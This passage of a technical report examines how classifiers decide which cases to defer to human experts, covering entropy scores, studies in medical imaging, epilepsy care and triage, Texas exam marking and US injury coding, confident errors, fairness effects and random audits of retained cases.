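Entropy is the same for the second and third lesions, although the network has conflicting evidence about the second and no evidence about the third. The evidential score differs between them, which could help identify unfamiliar or poor-quality images. But it gives the second lesion the same low uncertainty as the first, so a cut-off on this score alone would let the network classify the second lesion despite evenly split evidence. Training discourages evidence for the wrong class, which may make such cases rare. The deferral results are for the evidential score, and a hospital that used entropy with an ordinary network could get better or worse results.

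The network's accuracy on all cases also depended on its inputs, falling from 92.4% to 86.5% without age, sex and lesion site. When this information prevents an error, it also removes the need for an expert to review the case.

### Missed disease among the confident answers

Accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses most of the disease. In the Dutch data, clearing every woman would have been right for 99.1% of the examinations but found no cancers. Verboom and colleagues therefore reported recalls and cancers found. Mahin and Li reported how accuracy rose with deferral. Their network had missed 149 of the 1,954 lesions that needed a biopsy, but they did not report how many of those 149 remained among the cases that were not deferred.

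An endoscopy study shows how much can be missed by looking only at accuracy on the cases a classifier retains. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell diseased from normal images of the digestive tract, averaged their probabilities and computed the entropy of the result. They used base-2 logarithms, so with two classes the entropy runs from 0 to 1 without further normalisation.

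They tested the ensemble in two ways. When the training and test images came from the same random mix, it was right on 96.6% of the images and on every one of the most confident quarter. In the harder test, they trained it on 837 images of one resolution and tested it on 5,909 images of other resolutions, to imitate a change of equipment. Accuracy fell to 68.3%. Deferral then had this effect:

| Coverage | Images kept | Retained accuracy | Diseased images recognised | Normal images recognised |
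|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 68.3% | 46.1% | 84.5% |
| 75% | 4,432 | 72.7% | | |
| 50% | 2,954 | 77.5% | | |
| 25% | 1,477 | 85.2% | 61.1% | 98.5% |

Retained accuracy rose by 17 points, which looks like a success. But on the quarter of images about which the ensemble was most certain, it still missed 39% of the disease. The percentages in the bottom row imply roughly these numbers:

| | Diseased | Normal |
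|---|---|---|
| Ensemble answered "diseased" | 321 | 14 |
| Ensemble answered "normal" | 204 | 938 |

Of the 218 mistakes, 204 were missed disease. "Diseased" answers were right 96% of the time, but "normal" answers only 82%. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues write that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases", but nearly one in five of those cases was diseased. Even if experts read all 4,432 deferred images perfectly, the system would still miss about 200 diseased images, because it did not defer them.

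A separate, stricter cut-off for "normal" predictions would suit this ensemble better. At least until it is trained on more varied images, it could keep only its confident "diseased" predictions and defer all other cases to experts. A target for accuracy on the retained cases should therefore come with a minimum sensitivity on those cases.

Temperature scaling on some of the new images lowered the calibration error from 0.172 to about 0.04, but it would not have helped to choose which cases to defer. The classifier would still have been most confident about the same quarter of the images, and would have missed the same cases of disease among them.

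The choice of confidence score made little difference. At 25% coverage, accuracy on the retained cases was 85.2% with the ensemble's entropy and 84.3% with the top probability of a single network. With only two classes, a classifier's entropy and top probability rank cases in the same order, so this small gain must come from averaging the five networks.

Deferring by entropy sent some difficult conditions to the experts. Images of ulcerative colitis, where inflammation can be subtle, had average entropies from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.32 for polyps and 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. The researchers also tested the method on 73 patients with lesions of the larynx. The quarter with the most confident predictions were all classified correctly, but that is only about 18 people.

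#### Chest X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray study in *Scientific Reports* uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which keeps a large number of healthy patients from hiding missed disease. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes how the study's network computes a separate two-class entropy for each of four conditions, so it can answer on one condition and defer on another in the same image. The researchers set the cut-offs at chosen points in the ranking of the scores, with either one cut-off for all conditions or a separate one for each.

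Yesil reports that balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09 when the network kept 70% of its predictions on a public set of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The listing for the study's code, apartsinprojects' *cxr-selective-rejection*, gives a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09. Both report improvements for all four conditions and gains on X-rays from two other collections. The method also helped when the test images came from a collection left out of training, which is encouraging after the endoscopy results.

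Balanced accuracy can still be high when a classifier misses much of the disease, because very high specificity can offset poor sensitivity. In the endoscopy study, balanced accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but the ensemble still missed 39% of the disease among the images that were not deferred.

Even if the network keeps 70% of its predictions, radiologists may still need to read more than 30% of the X-rays. Suppose it defers 30% of its predictions on each of the four conditions. If the deferrals were independent, 76% of the X-rays would have at least one and would need a radiologist. If they all fell on the same images, the figure would be 30%. The published summaries don't give the overlap, so the workload can't be calculated from them. No radiologist decided the deferred findings, so the study doesn't measure the combined accuracy of the network and radiologists. One reason to test this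 with real readers is that, in the survey of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, missed treatments rose when an AI system deferred on part of a case.

### The imaging studies compared

The table leaves out the trials of triage by cancer risk. The last column matters most for judging whether deferral would improve care.

| Study | Design | Classes and score | Deferral rate | Result on kept cases | Experts' decisions on deferred cases |
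|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: Verboom and colleagues, reported by RSNA | Replay of past screening; cut-offs tested on a separate half | 2; entropy | 61.9% | 85.4% of cancers found, against 88.9% by double reading | Taken from records |
| Mammograms: Dvijotham and colleagues (CoDoC) | Replay of past screening | 2; range of AI scores learned from clinicians' results | Workload cut by 66% | For the whole system, 25% fewer false alarms at the same rate of missed cancers | Taken from records |
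| Mammograms: Kim and colleagues, reported by Hall | Reader test with AI advice | 2; score not named | None; the AI only advises | Not applicable | Measured for all cases together |
| Retinopathy: Leibig and colleagues | Existing photographs | 2; variation between dropout runs | Up to 20% | Sensitivity above 85%, specificity above 80% | Not measured |
| Retinopathy: Islam and colleagues | 85 test eyes | 3; entropy | None tested | Not applicable | Not measured |
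| Ovarian ultrasound: Garcia-Atutxa and colleagues | Cross-validation, one hospital | 8; entropy | 10% proposed | About 96% to 98% accuracy, calculated from error rates | Not measured |
| Skin lesions: Mahin and Li | Cross-validation, public archive | 2; evidential uncertainty | 10% and 20% | 95.1% and 98.2% accuracy | Not measured |
| Digestive tract: Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues | Test on images of other resolutions | 2; entropy of an ensemble | 75% | 85.2% accuracy, but 39% of disease missed | Not measured |
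| Chest X-rays: reported by Yesil | Three public collections | 2 for each of four conditions; entropy | 30% of predictions | Balanced accuracy up by 0.07 to 0.09 | Not measured |

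## Results in clinical text, exam marking and official statistics

None of the four systems in this section relies on entropy alone to decide which cases go to a person. Two are research systems tested on patient records. The other two are in routine use, one marking written answers in Texas school tests and the other coding reports of workplace injuries for the US government. The two in routine use provide better evidence on deferral because people actually decided the deferred cases.

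### Choosing epilepsy drugs in Uganda

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a child's clinic notes and recommends a regimen of one or more of ten epilepsy drugs. The notes came from two groups of patients at Ugandan referral centres. The system compared a language model's suggestions for 50 patients in the first group with the doctors' prescriptions and revised the model's instructions after each batch. The researchers kept five versions of the instructions.

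For a new visit, each version lists three regimens, which get probabilities of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 in that order. The system averages these over the five versions, giving more weight to those that did better on validation patients. Its confidence score is the top probability, not entropy. The table shows how often its first choice matched the doctor's prescription.

| Visits the system keeps | First group | Second group |
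|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All visits | 70% | 75% |

The study's abstract reports 95% for deferring half the cases, but this figure is for the second group only. Judging from the averages, the system matched the doctor on about 50% of the deferred visits in the first group and 55% in the second, so the score separated easy visits from hard ones well.

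#### Agreement with a doctor is not a good outcome

A match means that the system chose the same drugs as the doctor, not that the drugs stopped the child's seizures. Doctors in these clinics also have to consider which drugs are in stock and what families can afford, so a system that copies them learns those limits too. The comparison ignores doses, so a prescription too weak for a growing child still counts as a match. Notes on whether seizures had improved don't show whether the drugs chosen at that visit worked, because they describe the period before it.

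The system's answer can be acceptable even when it doesn't match the patient's prescription. Two neurologists reviewed 60 visits handled by a simpler version of the system. They accepted its answer in 104 of 120 judgements, although the researchers had picked mostly patients whose prescriptions it had failed to match.

Agreement is also easy when treatment stays the same. In the first group, repeating the last prescription would have matched 85% of follow-up visits. When the doctor changed the drugs, the new regimen was among the system's three suggestions only 39% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. The confident half probably contains many visits with no change, but the study doesn't report how many.

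The study can't measure the system's accuracy, because it counts the doctor's prescription as the correct answer. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. They write that the system could "auto-handle" the confident half, but also that any real use would need a clinician to oversee every recommendation.

Entropy would need care here because ten drugs allow 1,023 possible regimens. If all five versions listed the same three regimens in the same order, entropy confidence would be 0.93 and the top probability would be 0.85. An even split between two regimens would lower the top probability to 0.50, but entropy confidence would still be 0.90.

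### Emergency triage with a penalty for under-triage

Emergency department staff give each arriving patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Under-triage (giving a patient too low a priority) can delay urgent care, while over-triage mainly wastes resources. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence score that treats under-triage as the worse error.

Their model combines two predictions, one from the patient's vital signs and other recorded data, and one from the short text describing the complaint. The confidence score is a weighted sum of seven signals, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The signals include how complete the data are, how far the two predictions agree, and the margin of the combined prediction. Entropy confidence contributes only indirectly, as one of three parts of the signal for how reliable the text is.

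During training, each level of under-triage is penalised three times as heavily as a level of over-triage. Suppose a patient's true level is 2, and one prediction gives a probability of 70% to level 2 and 30% to level 3, while another gives 70% to level 2 and 30% to level 1. Entropy, top probability and margin are the same for both, but the expected penalty is three times as high for the first. Training multiplies each case's expected penalty by its confidence score, which lowers the score where a dangerous mistake is likely. A further penalty stops training from giving every case a low score.

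Qiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of American hospital records. The larger, MIMIC-IV-ED, covers 418,100 visits by 201,252 patients, and they held out a fifth of the patients for testing. The table gives the average triage penalty on the cases that remained after the system deferred 20%. All three scores ranked the same predictions.

| Confidence score | MIMIC-IV-ED | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
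| Top probability | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Existing cost-aware method | 0.239 | 0.283 |
| CRS-Triage | 0.208 | 0.247 |

On MIMIC-IV-ED, the model under-triaged 9.6% of all patients and 4.7% of those it kept. Deferring a fifth of the patients removed about 60% of the under-triage from the model's own decisions. On MC-MED, the model was right on only about 31% of the patients it deferred, as inferred from the published error rates, so staff could improve on it without being very accurate. However, no staff took part, and the model was scored against triage levels already recorded in the hospital data.

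The penalty mattered more than the number of signals. When Qiang and colleagues trained the score with an ordinary classification loss instead, its result on MIMIC-IV-ED worsened from 0.208 to 0.258, which put it behind the existing cost-aware method. They didn't test entropy as a separate score, but entropy, like top probability, doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous.

### Marking written answers in Texas

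Texas uses a scoring engine to mark the written answers in its state STAAR tests. People then score at least a quarter of the answers, and their score always replaces the engine's, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Texas introduced the engine mainly to save money, because a redesign of the tests had greatly increased the amount of writing to mark. The Austin Chronicle reports a saving of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024.

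The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how this worked for 9.69 million reading and language arts answers. People scored 28.2% of them. About 16% of all answers went to people because of low confidence, nearly 10% as a random check, and 2% because the answer or its score was unusual.

The confidence score is an estimate of the chance that the engine's score matches the final human score, not an entropy. A separate statistical model calculates it from the engine's outputs. The agency converted the estimates into percentiles for each question and sent answers below the 10th percentile to people, a form of fixed-percentage deferral. The share sent to people rose above 10% because the agency retrained the engine on the new answers, and people scored any answer that either version had flagged.

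The next table shows how often scores matched exactly, averaged over the 16 questions with short answers.

| Short answers | Two human markers agree | Engine agrees with the final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

Human markers also agreed less on the low-confidence answers, but the engine's agreement fell much further. The engine did slightly better than a second human marker on the random sample, but 6.4 points worse on the low-confidence answers. If agreement between markers is a fair guide to a single marker's reliability, sending 16% of short answers to people raised overall agreement by about one percentage point. This is a rough estimate, because experts settle disagreements between markers before the engine's score is compared with the final score.

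The average hides large differences between questions. On one ninth-grade question, the engine agreed with the final score on 95.1% of low-confidence answers, while two people agreed on 94.6%. On a tenth-grade question, the figures were 59.6% and 76.6%. People marked more than 70,000 low-confidence answers to each. Because the same percentile was used for every question, people spent a great deal of time marking answers on which they did no better than the engine. A separate cut-off for each question, based on where people do better than the engine, would make better use of the same markers.

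Entropy could replace the agency's score, since the engine computes a probability for each possible mark. For one-point questions, entropy would rank answers as top probability does. For essays, which receive up to six points for ideas, entropy would be the same for a split between 2 and 3 points as for a split between 0 and 6. The agency's score also doesn't reflect the size of a likely error, because it predicts only whether the marks match exactly. A separate rule sends some essays to people when the engine's two internal models give very different marks.

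#### The dispute over zeros

NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros* reports that some school superintendents questioned the automated scoring after seeing more zeros than before. The agency attributed the increase to a new marking guide, not the scoring engine. The scores matter a great deal to districts because the state can take over those that do badly.

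The agency's 2024 figures partly support its reply. In the random sample, the engine and the human markers gave similar average scores on every question, but this comparison excludes answers that received an automatic zero. About 10% of essays got one without any human check, mostly because they contained eight words or fewer or consisted largely of text copied from the test. Many of these zeros are probably deserved, but the agreement figures can't show how many. The rules that assign them don't use the confidence score, so improving it would not send any of these essays to a person.

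Dallas later had thousands of tests rescored, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A district has good reason to choose tests that look underscored, so this doesn't mean that a third of all the engine's scores are too low. Two human markers disagree on about a quarter of two-point short answers, so some scores would change even if people had marked every test the first time. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state, told the newspaper that the process is nothing like asking ChatGPT for a score.

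### Coding workplace injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses each year. Each needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source. Staff assigned every code by hand until 2014, when the bureau began using a classifier to assign some of them.

The score is the top probability. The classifier assigns a code if its probability is above a cut-off, and staff assign the rest. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, describes how the bureau looked for the cut-off:

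1. Take 1,000 past cases and have a panel of experts determine the correct codes.
2. For each possible cut-off, use the classifier's code when its probability is above the cut-off and the original human code when it is below.
3. Compare the combined codes with the experts' codes, and find the cut-off that gives the best overall quality.

This method measures system accuracy directly, which few of the medical studies could do. It also works with entropy confidence in place of top probability. It ignores the cost of staff time, so it could send cases to people for a tiny gain in accuracy. With 1,000 cases, only 100 or so may be near the bottom of the ranking, too few to tell whether staff are slightly better than the classifier there. Measure doesn't give the cut-offs that the bureau chose.

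The human codes were less accurate than one might expect, even though they had already been through automatic checks and further review. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, compared them with a neural network's codes on the same kind of expert-checked sample.

| Code | Staff, full code | Network, full code | Network, first two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
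| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 94.4% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% | 95.8% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 84.1% |

The network was more accurate than staff for every type of code, so sending random cases to people would have made the statistics less accurate. These averages don't show whether staff are more accurate than the network on cases where its confidence is low.

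Some cases have no clear answer. When two experts coded the same case independently, they agreed only about 70% of the time. Measure gives the example of a "firefighter/paramedic", who fits two occupation codes. Deferral can't resolve such cases, which need clearer rules or more information from the employer.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics increased automation gradually. The table gives the percentage of codes that the classifier assigned, from the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

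| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 81% |

In 2022, staff assigned only 5% to 17% of these codes. The classifier had changed by then. According to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), the first neural network dates from 2018 and its replacement, built on an existing language model, from 2021. The accuracy figures from 2017 therefore don't describe the current system.

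Automation fell sharply in 2020 and, for every code except occupation, again in 2023. The bureau gives no reason for either fall. The 2020 fall coincided with the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the kinds of illness that workers reported. Measure had warned in 2017 that new versions of the coding systems might force a temporary return to manual coding. An organisation that automates most of its decisions still needs enough trained staff to make many of them manually if automation falls.

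The two-digit results show the value of merging classes that lead to the same action before computing entropy. The network assigned the right full event code 70% of the time and the right two-digit group 87% of the time, so many of its mistakes were between closely related codes. If a published table needs only the broad groups, a case doesn't need to go to staff just because the network's probability is split between two kinds of fall.

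## Errors made with high confidence, and how to monitor for them

Deferral can't catch confident errors, which are wrong answers that score above the cut-off. A stricter cut-off may have to defer nearly every case to catch them.

### Where confident errors come from

A classifier can put nearly all the probability on one class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. A network first reduces each input to a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the class probabilities from these alone. Training favours features that separate the listed classes, and the network may discard details that would show an input is unfamiliar. According to *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), networks sometimes give unfamiliar images almost the same features as familiar ones, and the probabilities then look ordinary too.

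The injury-coding networks that Smetana and colleagues applied to fatal accidents made errors with high confidence. The network for detecting amputations was right on 98.9% of familiar reports, but it predicted an amputation in 39 of 100 fatal accidents, although the researcher who labelled them had found none. The combined confidence score for the four main fields had the same average as on familiar reports, but the share of reports scoring at least 0.9 rose from 20% to 42%. An unexplained rise in very high scores is therefore as much a warning as a rise in low ones.

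A second cause of confident errors is that the true class is missing from the classifier's list. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network trained on African mammals that confidently classifies a South American jaguar as a leopard. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed animals, and the leopard is by far the closest match.

Entropy sometimes rises when a case belongs to a class that was missing from the training data. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a classifier trained on four of five subtypes of breast cancer. Average entropy was 0.133 on the familiar subtypes and 0.271 on the fifth. But if these figures use natural logarithms, the average entropy confidence for the fifth subtype was still about 0.80, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the classifier would probably have decided many of those cases itself instead of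 deferring them. The clearest sign of a missing class is that experts keep wanting to give an answer that isn't on the list. They need an "other" option so that these cases show up in their records.

A classifier can mistake rare classes for common ones even when its probabilities are right. Suppose 2% of the lesions that look a certain way are melanomas, the rest are common moles, and nothing in the photographs separates them. A perfectly calibrated two-class classifier gives each lesion a 98% probability of being a mole, which is an entropy confidence of 0.86. It labels them all as moles, so it is right 98% of the time but misses every melanoma in the group. The sign of this error is that the classifier predicts the rare class much less often than it occurs.

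Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured a similar effect on 15 data sets, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital records. They used conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible classes instead of one answer. The system decides a case if its set contains exactly one class, and otherwise passes it to a person. When they used one cut-off for all classes, chosen so that 90% of the sets would contain the true class, the sets contained it for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average, and for under 1% in the worst data set. Common cases dominate the labelled sample, so they determine the cut-off.

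Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised that figure from 30.5% to 92.2%. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) takes the same approach to deferral in general, looking for the lowest deferral rate that keeps each class's error rate within a limit.

Finally, the training labels may be consistently wrong. If a clinic's records mislabel one variety of melanoma as a mole, the classifier learns to do the same, and the more consistent the records are, the more confident it becomes. Test cases from the same records contain the same mistake, so accuracy and calibration look good. The error shows only when someone checks confident answers against an independent source, such as a biopsy, and finds the same mistake repeated on similar cases.

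Contradictory labels are easier to notice because they make the classifier unsure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, trained networks to tell two types of lung cancer apart on microscope slides. Software cuts each slide into small tiles, and every tile is labelled with the slide's diagnosis, even if it shows only healthy tissue. Healthy tissue appears on slides of both types, so similar tiles had opposite labels. They found a group of ambiguous tiles that made up two-thirds of the training set. Removing this group raised accuracy by about 3% on one collection of slides and 8% on another.

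### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Any two cases with the same class probabilities have the same entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one. A 50/50 split between melanoma and common mole can mean that the network has learned from many such lesions, half of which were melanomas. It can also mean that the lesion is unlike any training image and its features happen to fall between the two classes.

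The entropy of an unfamiliar case also depends partly on chance. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that networks trained on the same data can give very different probabilities for an input far from that data. Some of these networks give an unfamiliar input lower entropy than an ambiguous familiar one, and there is no way to know in advance which ones will.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that softmax probabilities carry some information about whether a case is unfamiliar. They can help when nearly all familiar cases are clear, because high entropy is then unusual. They help less when the training data contain many ambiguous cases, as medical data often do, because those cases also have high entropy.

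### Splitting entropy into two parts

An ensemble provides information that a single network can't. The entropy of its averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement between them

Subtraction gives the second part, which researchers call mutual information. The three cases below have two networks and two classes, and use base-2 logarithms so that entropy runs from 0 to 1.

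| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Case B | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Case C | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Cases A and B have the same total uncertainty. In case A, both networks give roughly even probabilities, which suggests that the case is ambiguous. More training examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, but another test, a better photograph or the patient's history might. In case B, each network is nearly certain but they give opposite answers, which suggests that the training data aren't sufficient to determine the answer. An expert should label the case, and the team should add it and others like it to the training data. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) calls the uncertainty that comes from this kind of disagreement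 reducible in principle.

Case C could be an easy case or an error that both networks share. The split doesn't distinguish between these, so confident answers still need checking.

#### How well the split works

In practice, the two parts mostly rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found them so strongly correlated on ImageNet photographs that they measured almost the same thing. Some correlation is unavoidable, since the images that people find ambiguous also tend to be those that networks have learned least about. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither this split nor another common method separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

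*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is mathematical. When a small ensemble is confident, disagreement can make up only a small share of the total entropy. With two networks and a total entropy of 0.29, as in case C, disagreement is greatest when one network is completely certain and the other gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The average entropy is then 0.23 and the disagreement only 0.05, or 18% of the total. With ten networks and the same total, disagreement can reach 0.19, or 65%, when nine are certain and the tenth is split 50/50.

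Another experiment used ensembles of different sizes, trained on small photographs and handwritten digits, with three classes left out to serve as unfamiliar cases. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the disagreement between them shrank to about 20% of total entropy. The networks' average entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, often detected the unfamiliar classes better than disagreement did. Adding networks improved detection and raised disagreement's share of total entropy, but it takes more computation.

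Total entropy seems to be enough for deciding whether to defer. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) compared total entropy with each of its two parts on four tasks involving brain tumours. Total entropy identified errors about as well as either part on all four. Disagreement alone was generally weaker on two of them, predicting a tumour's grade and a genetic change called 1p/19q co-deletion. The split between the two parts is better used as a hint about what to do with a case after deferral.

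### Detecting unfamiliar cancer types

A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs can stop a case before the classifier's answer is used. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* supports using such a detector alongside a score based on class probabilities. Scores of that kind were good at finding ambiguous images, while scores that compare a network's internal response with its responses to training images found unfamiliar images but not ambiguous ones. The best detector of completely invalid images was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilds clothing badly, and the size of its error identified clothing images almost perfectly. The method may fail when the autoencoder is trained on clothing and given digits, because a network that can rebuild complicated images can often rebuild simple ones too.

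Zhang and colleagues built such a check into TRUECAM, their system for lung cancer slides (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026). They tested it on slides from 631 patients with cancers of other organs. Ordinary networks often labelled these slides as one of two types of lung cancer.

TRUECAM changes the network so that very different inputs get very different features, which makes the network less likely to mistake an unfamiliar slide for a familiar one. It also discards ambiguous tiles, averages the top probability over a selection of the remaining ones, and flags the slide as unfamiliar if the average is low. This raised the AUROC for telling unfamiliar slides from lung slides to 0.949, from 0.876 with the ordinary network. In the modified network, top probability worked better than the purpose-built measure of uncertainty, so class probabilities can help to detect unfamiliar inputs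 if the network is designed for it.

Guarantees fail without the check. TRUECAM uses conformal prediction to give each patient a set of possible diagnoses, which should contain the true one for 95% of patients. When the researchers mixed lung and other cancers in equal numbers and switched the check off, the sets contained the true diagnosis for only 47.8% of patients. We would expect about half of 95%, because half the patients had a disease that TRUECAM could not include in its sets.

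However, catching 99% of the unfamiliar slides also meant rejecting 39% of the lung slides. If 10 of every 1,000 slides were unfamiliar, pathologists would have to read about 386 ordinary lung slides to catch them. A looser cut-off would miss more unfamiliar slides. The researchers also note that a cut-off chosen using these unfamiliar slides could miss new kinds. When some unfamiliar slides are likely to get through, TRUECAM therefore applies a correction that defers more cases by putting both diagnoses in more prediction sets.

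### Unequal effects on groups

Confident errors can be concentrated in one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested deferral on five data sets and found that it raised average accuracy on the retained cases but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups. On one set of sentence pairs, keeping only the more confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs of faces classified by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier deferred more.

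Confident errors often occur because a classifier has learned a shortcut. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to identify the fluid by detecting the tube. It then confidently misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, because the sign it relies on is clearly absent. These patients may still need a diagnosis and treatment.

Deferral sends uncertain cases to experts, so it helps a group of patients only if the classifier is uncertain about most of the cases it gets wrong in that group. In an invented example, the system defers 20% of 1,000 patients.

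| | Patients | Accuracy before deferral | Deferred | Right answers among deferred | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 900 | 90% | 150 | 75 | 98% |
| Group 2 | 100 | 45% | 50 | 25 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 85.5% | 200 | 100 | 94.4% |

In both groups, half of the deferred answers would have been right. Removing them raises accuracy on the remaining answers in group 1, where the classifier is usually right, and lowers it in group 2, where the classifier is usually wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that if a group's confidence scores follow a bell curve when the scores for wrong answers are counted as negative, deferring more cases raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

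These figures cover only the cases the classifier keeps. If experts were right on 90% of the deferred cases in each group, system accuracy would be 97% for group 1 and 65% for group 2, so the gap would shrink from 45 points to 32. The classifier would still often misclassify the group 2 patients whose cases it keeps. Results by group should include both accuracy on the retained cases and accuracy for the whole system.

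When Jones and colleagues trained networks to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, deferral improved results for every group. This training requires data with group labels. Zhang and colleagues narrowed some gaps without using group labels in training. By changing the network and removing ambiguous tiles, they cut the accuracy gap between racial groups by 38% on one collection and 78% on the other, compared with an ordinary network.

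Later studies show that the effect varies. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that deferral could improve or worsen equality between groups, unpredictably, depending on the data set. On five of its six measures of fairness, the best method didn't defer at all. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how school pupils will answer questions, with an overall deferral rate of 20%. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% among younger pupils and 22–29% among older ones.

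Unequal deferral rates can be a problem in themselves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) analyses entropy cut-offs under British law, using lending and predictions of reoffending as examples. A lender may have less data on some groups, or a classifier may be well calibrated overall but not within each group. Applicants from those groups then go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. The paper argues that this can be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

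They consider it legally safer to show the human decision-maker every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this improves decisions. The wildlife-photograph experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt it, because seeing the model's wrong answers made people less accurate.

Fairness tests rarely cover systems that defer cases to human experts. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the standard tests cover either deferral or fairness, but not both. Small groups are especially at risk, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), and they also provide the least data for detecting the problem.

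### A monitoring routine

The easiest check is to plot the deferral rate and the full distribution of scores every week, while keeping the cut-off fixed. Separate plots for each predicted class, site and group help locate a change. The average score is not enough, as the fatal-accident reports showed. The plots don't require labels, but they can't show whether the classifier's answers are right.

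The next check compares the experts with the model on the deferred cases, using the model's stored answers and, where possible, a later diagnosis or other independent outcome. The result at one site may not hold at another. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares AI with human practitioners in real clinical use. In the country or city where developers built the model, AI was right 82.9% of the time and practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, AI scored 74.1% and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

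Neither check reveals confident errors, because every case with a known answer came from below the cut-off. An organisation could review deferred cases for years without finding one. It therefore has to audit a random sample of the cases that the model decided alone:

1. Choose retained cases at random, for example ten a day for 30 days.
2. Mix them into the experts' ordinary queue, without the model's answer or any sign that they are audit cases.
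3. Compare the model's answers with the experts', and settle disagreements with a second expert or an independent test.
4. Count the model's errors and compute an upper bound on the error rate.

If the true error rate is u, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases audited. For 300 cases, that is about 1%. The next table uses the Clopper–Pearson bound from the section on cut-offs.

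| Errors found in 300 audited cases | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

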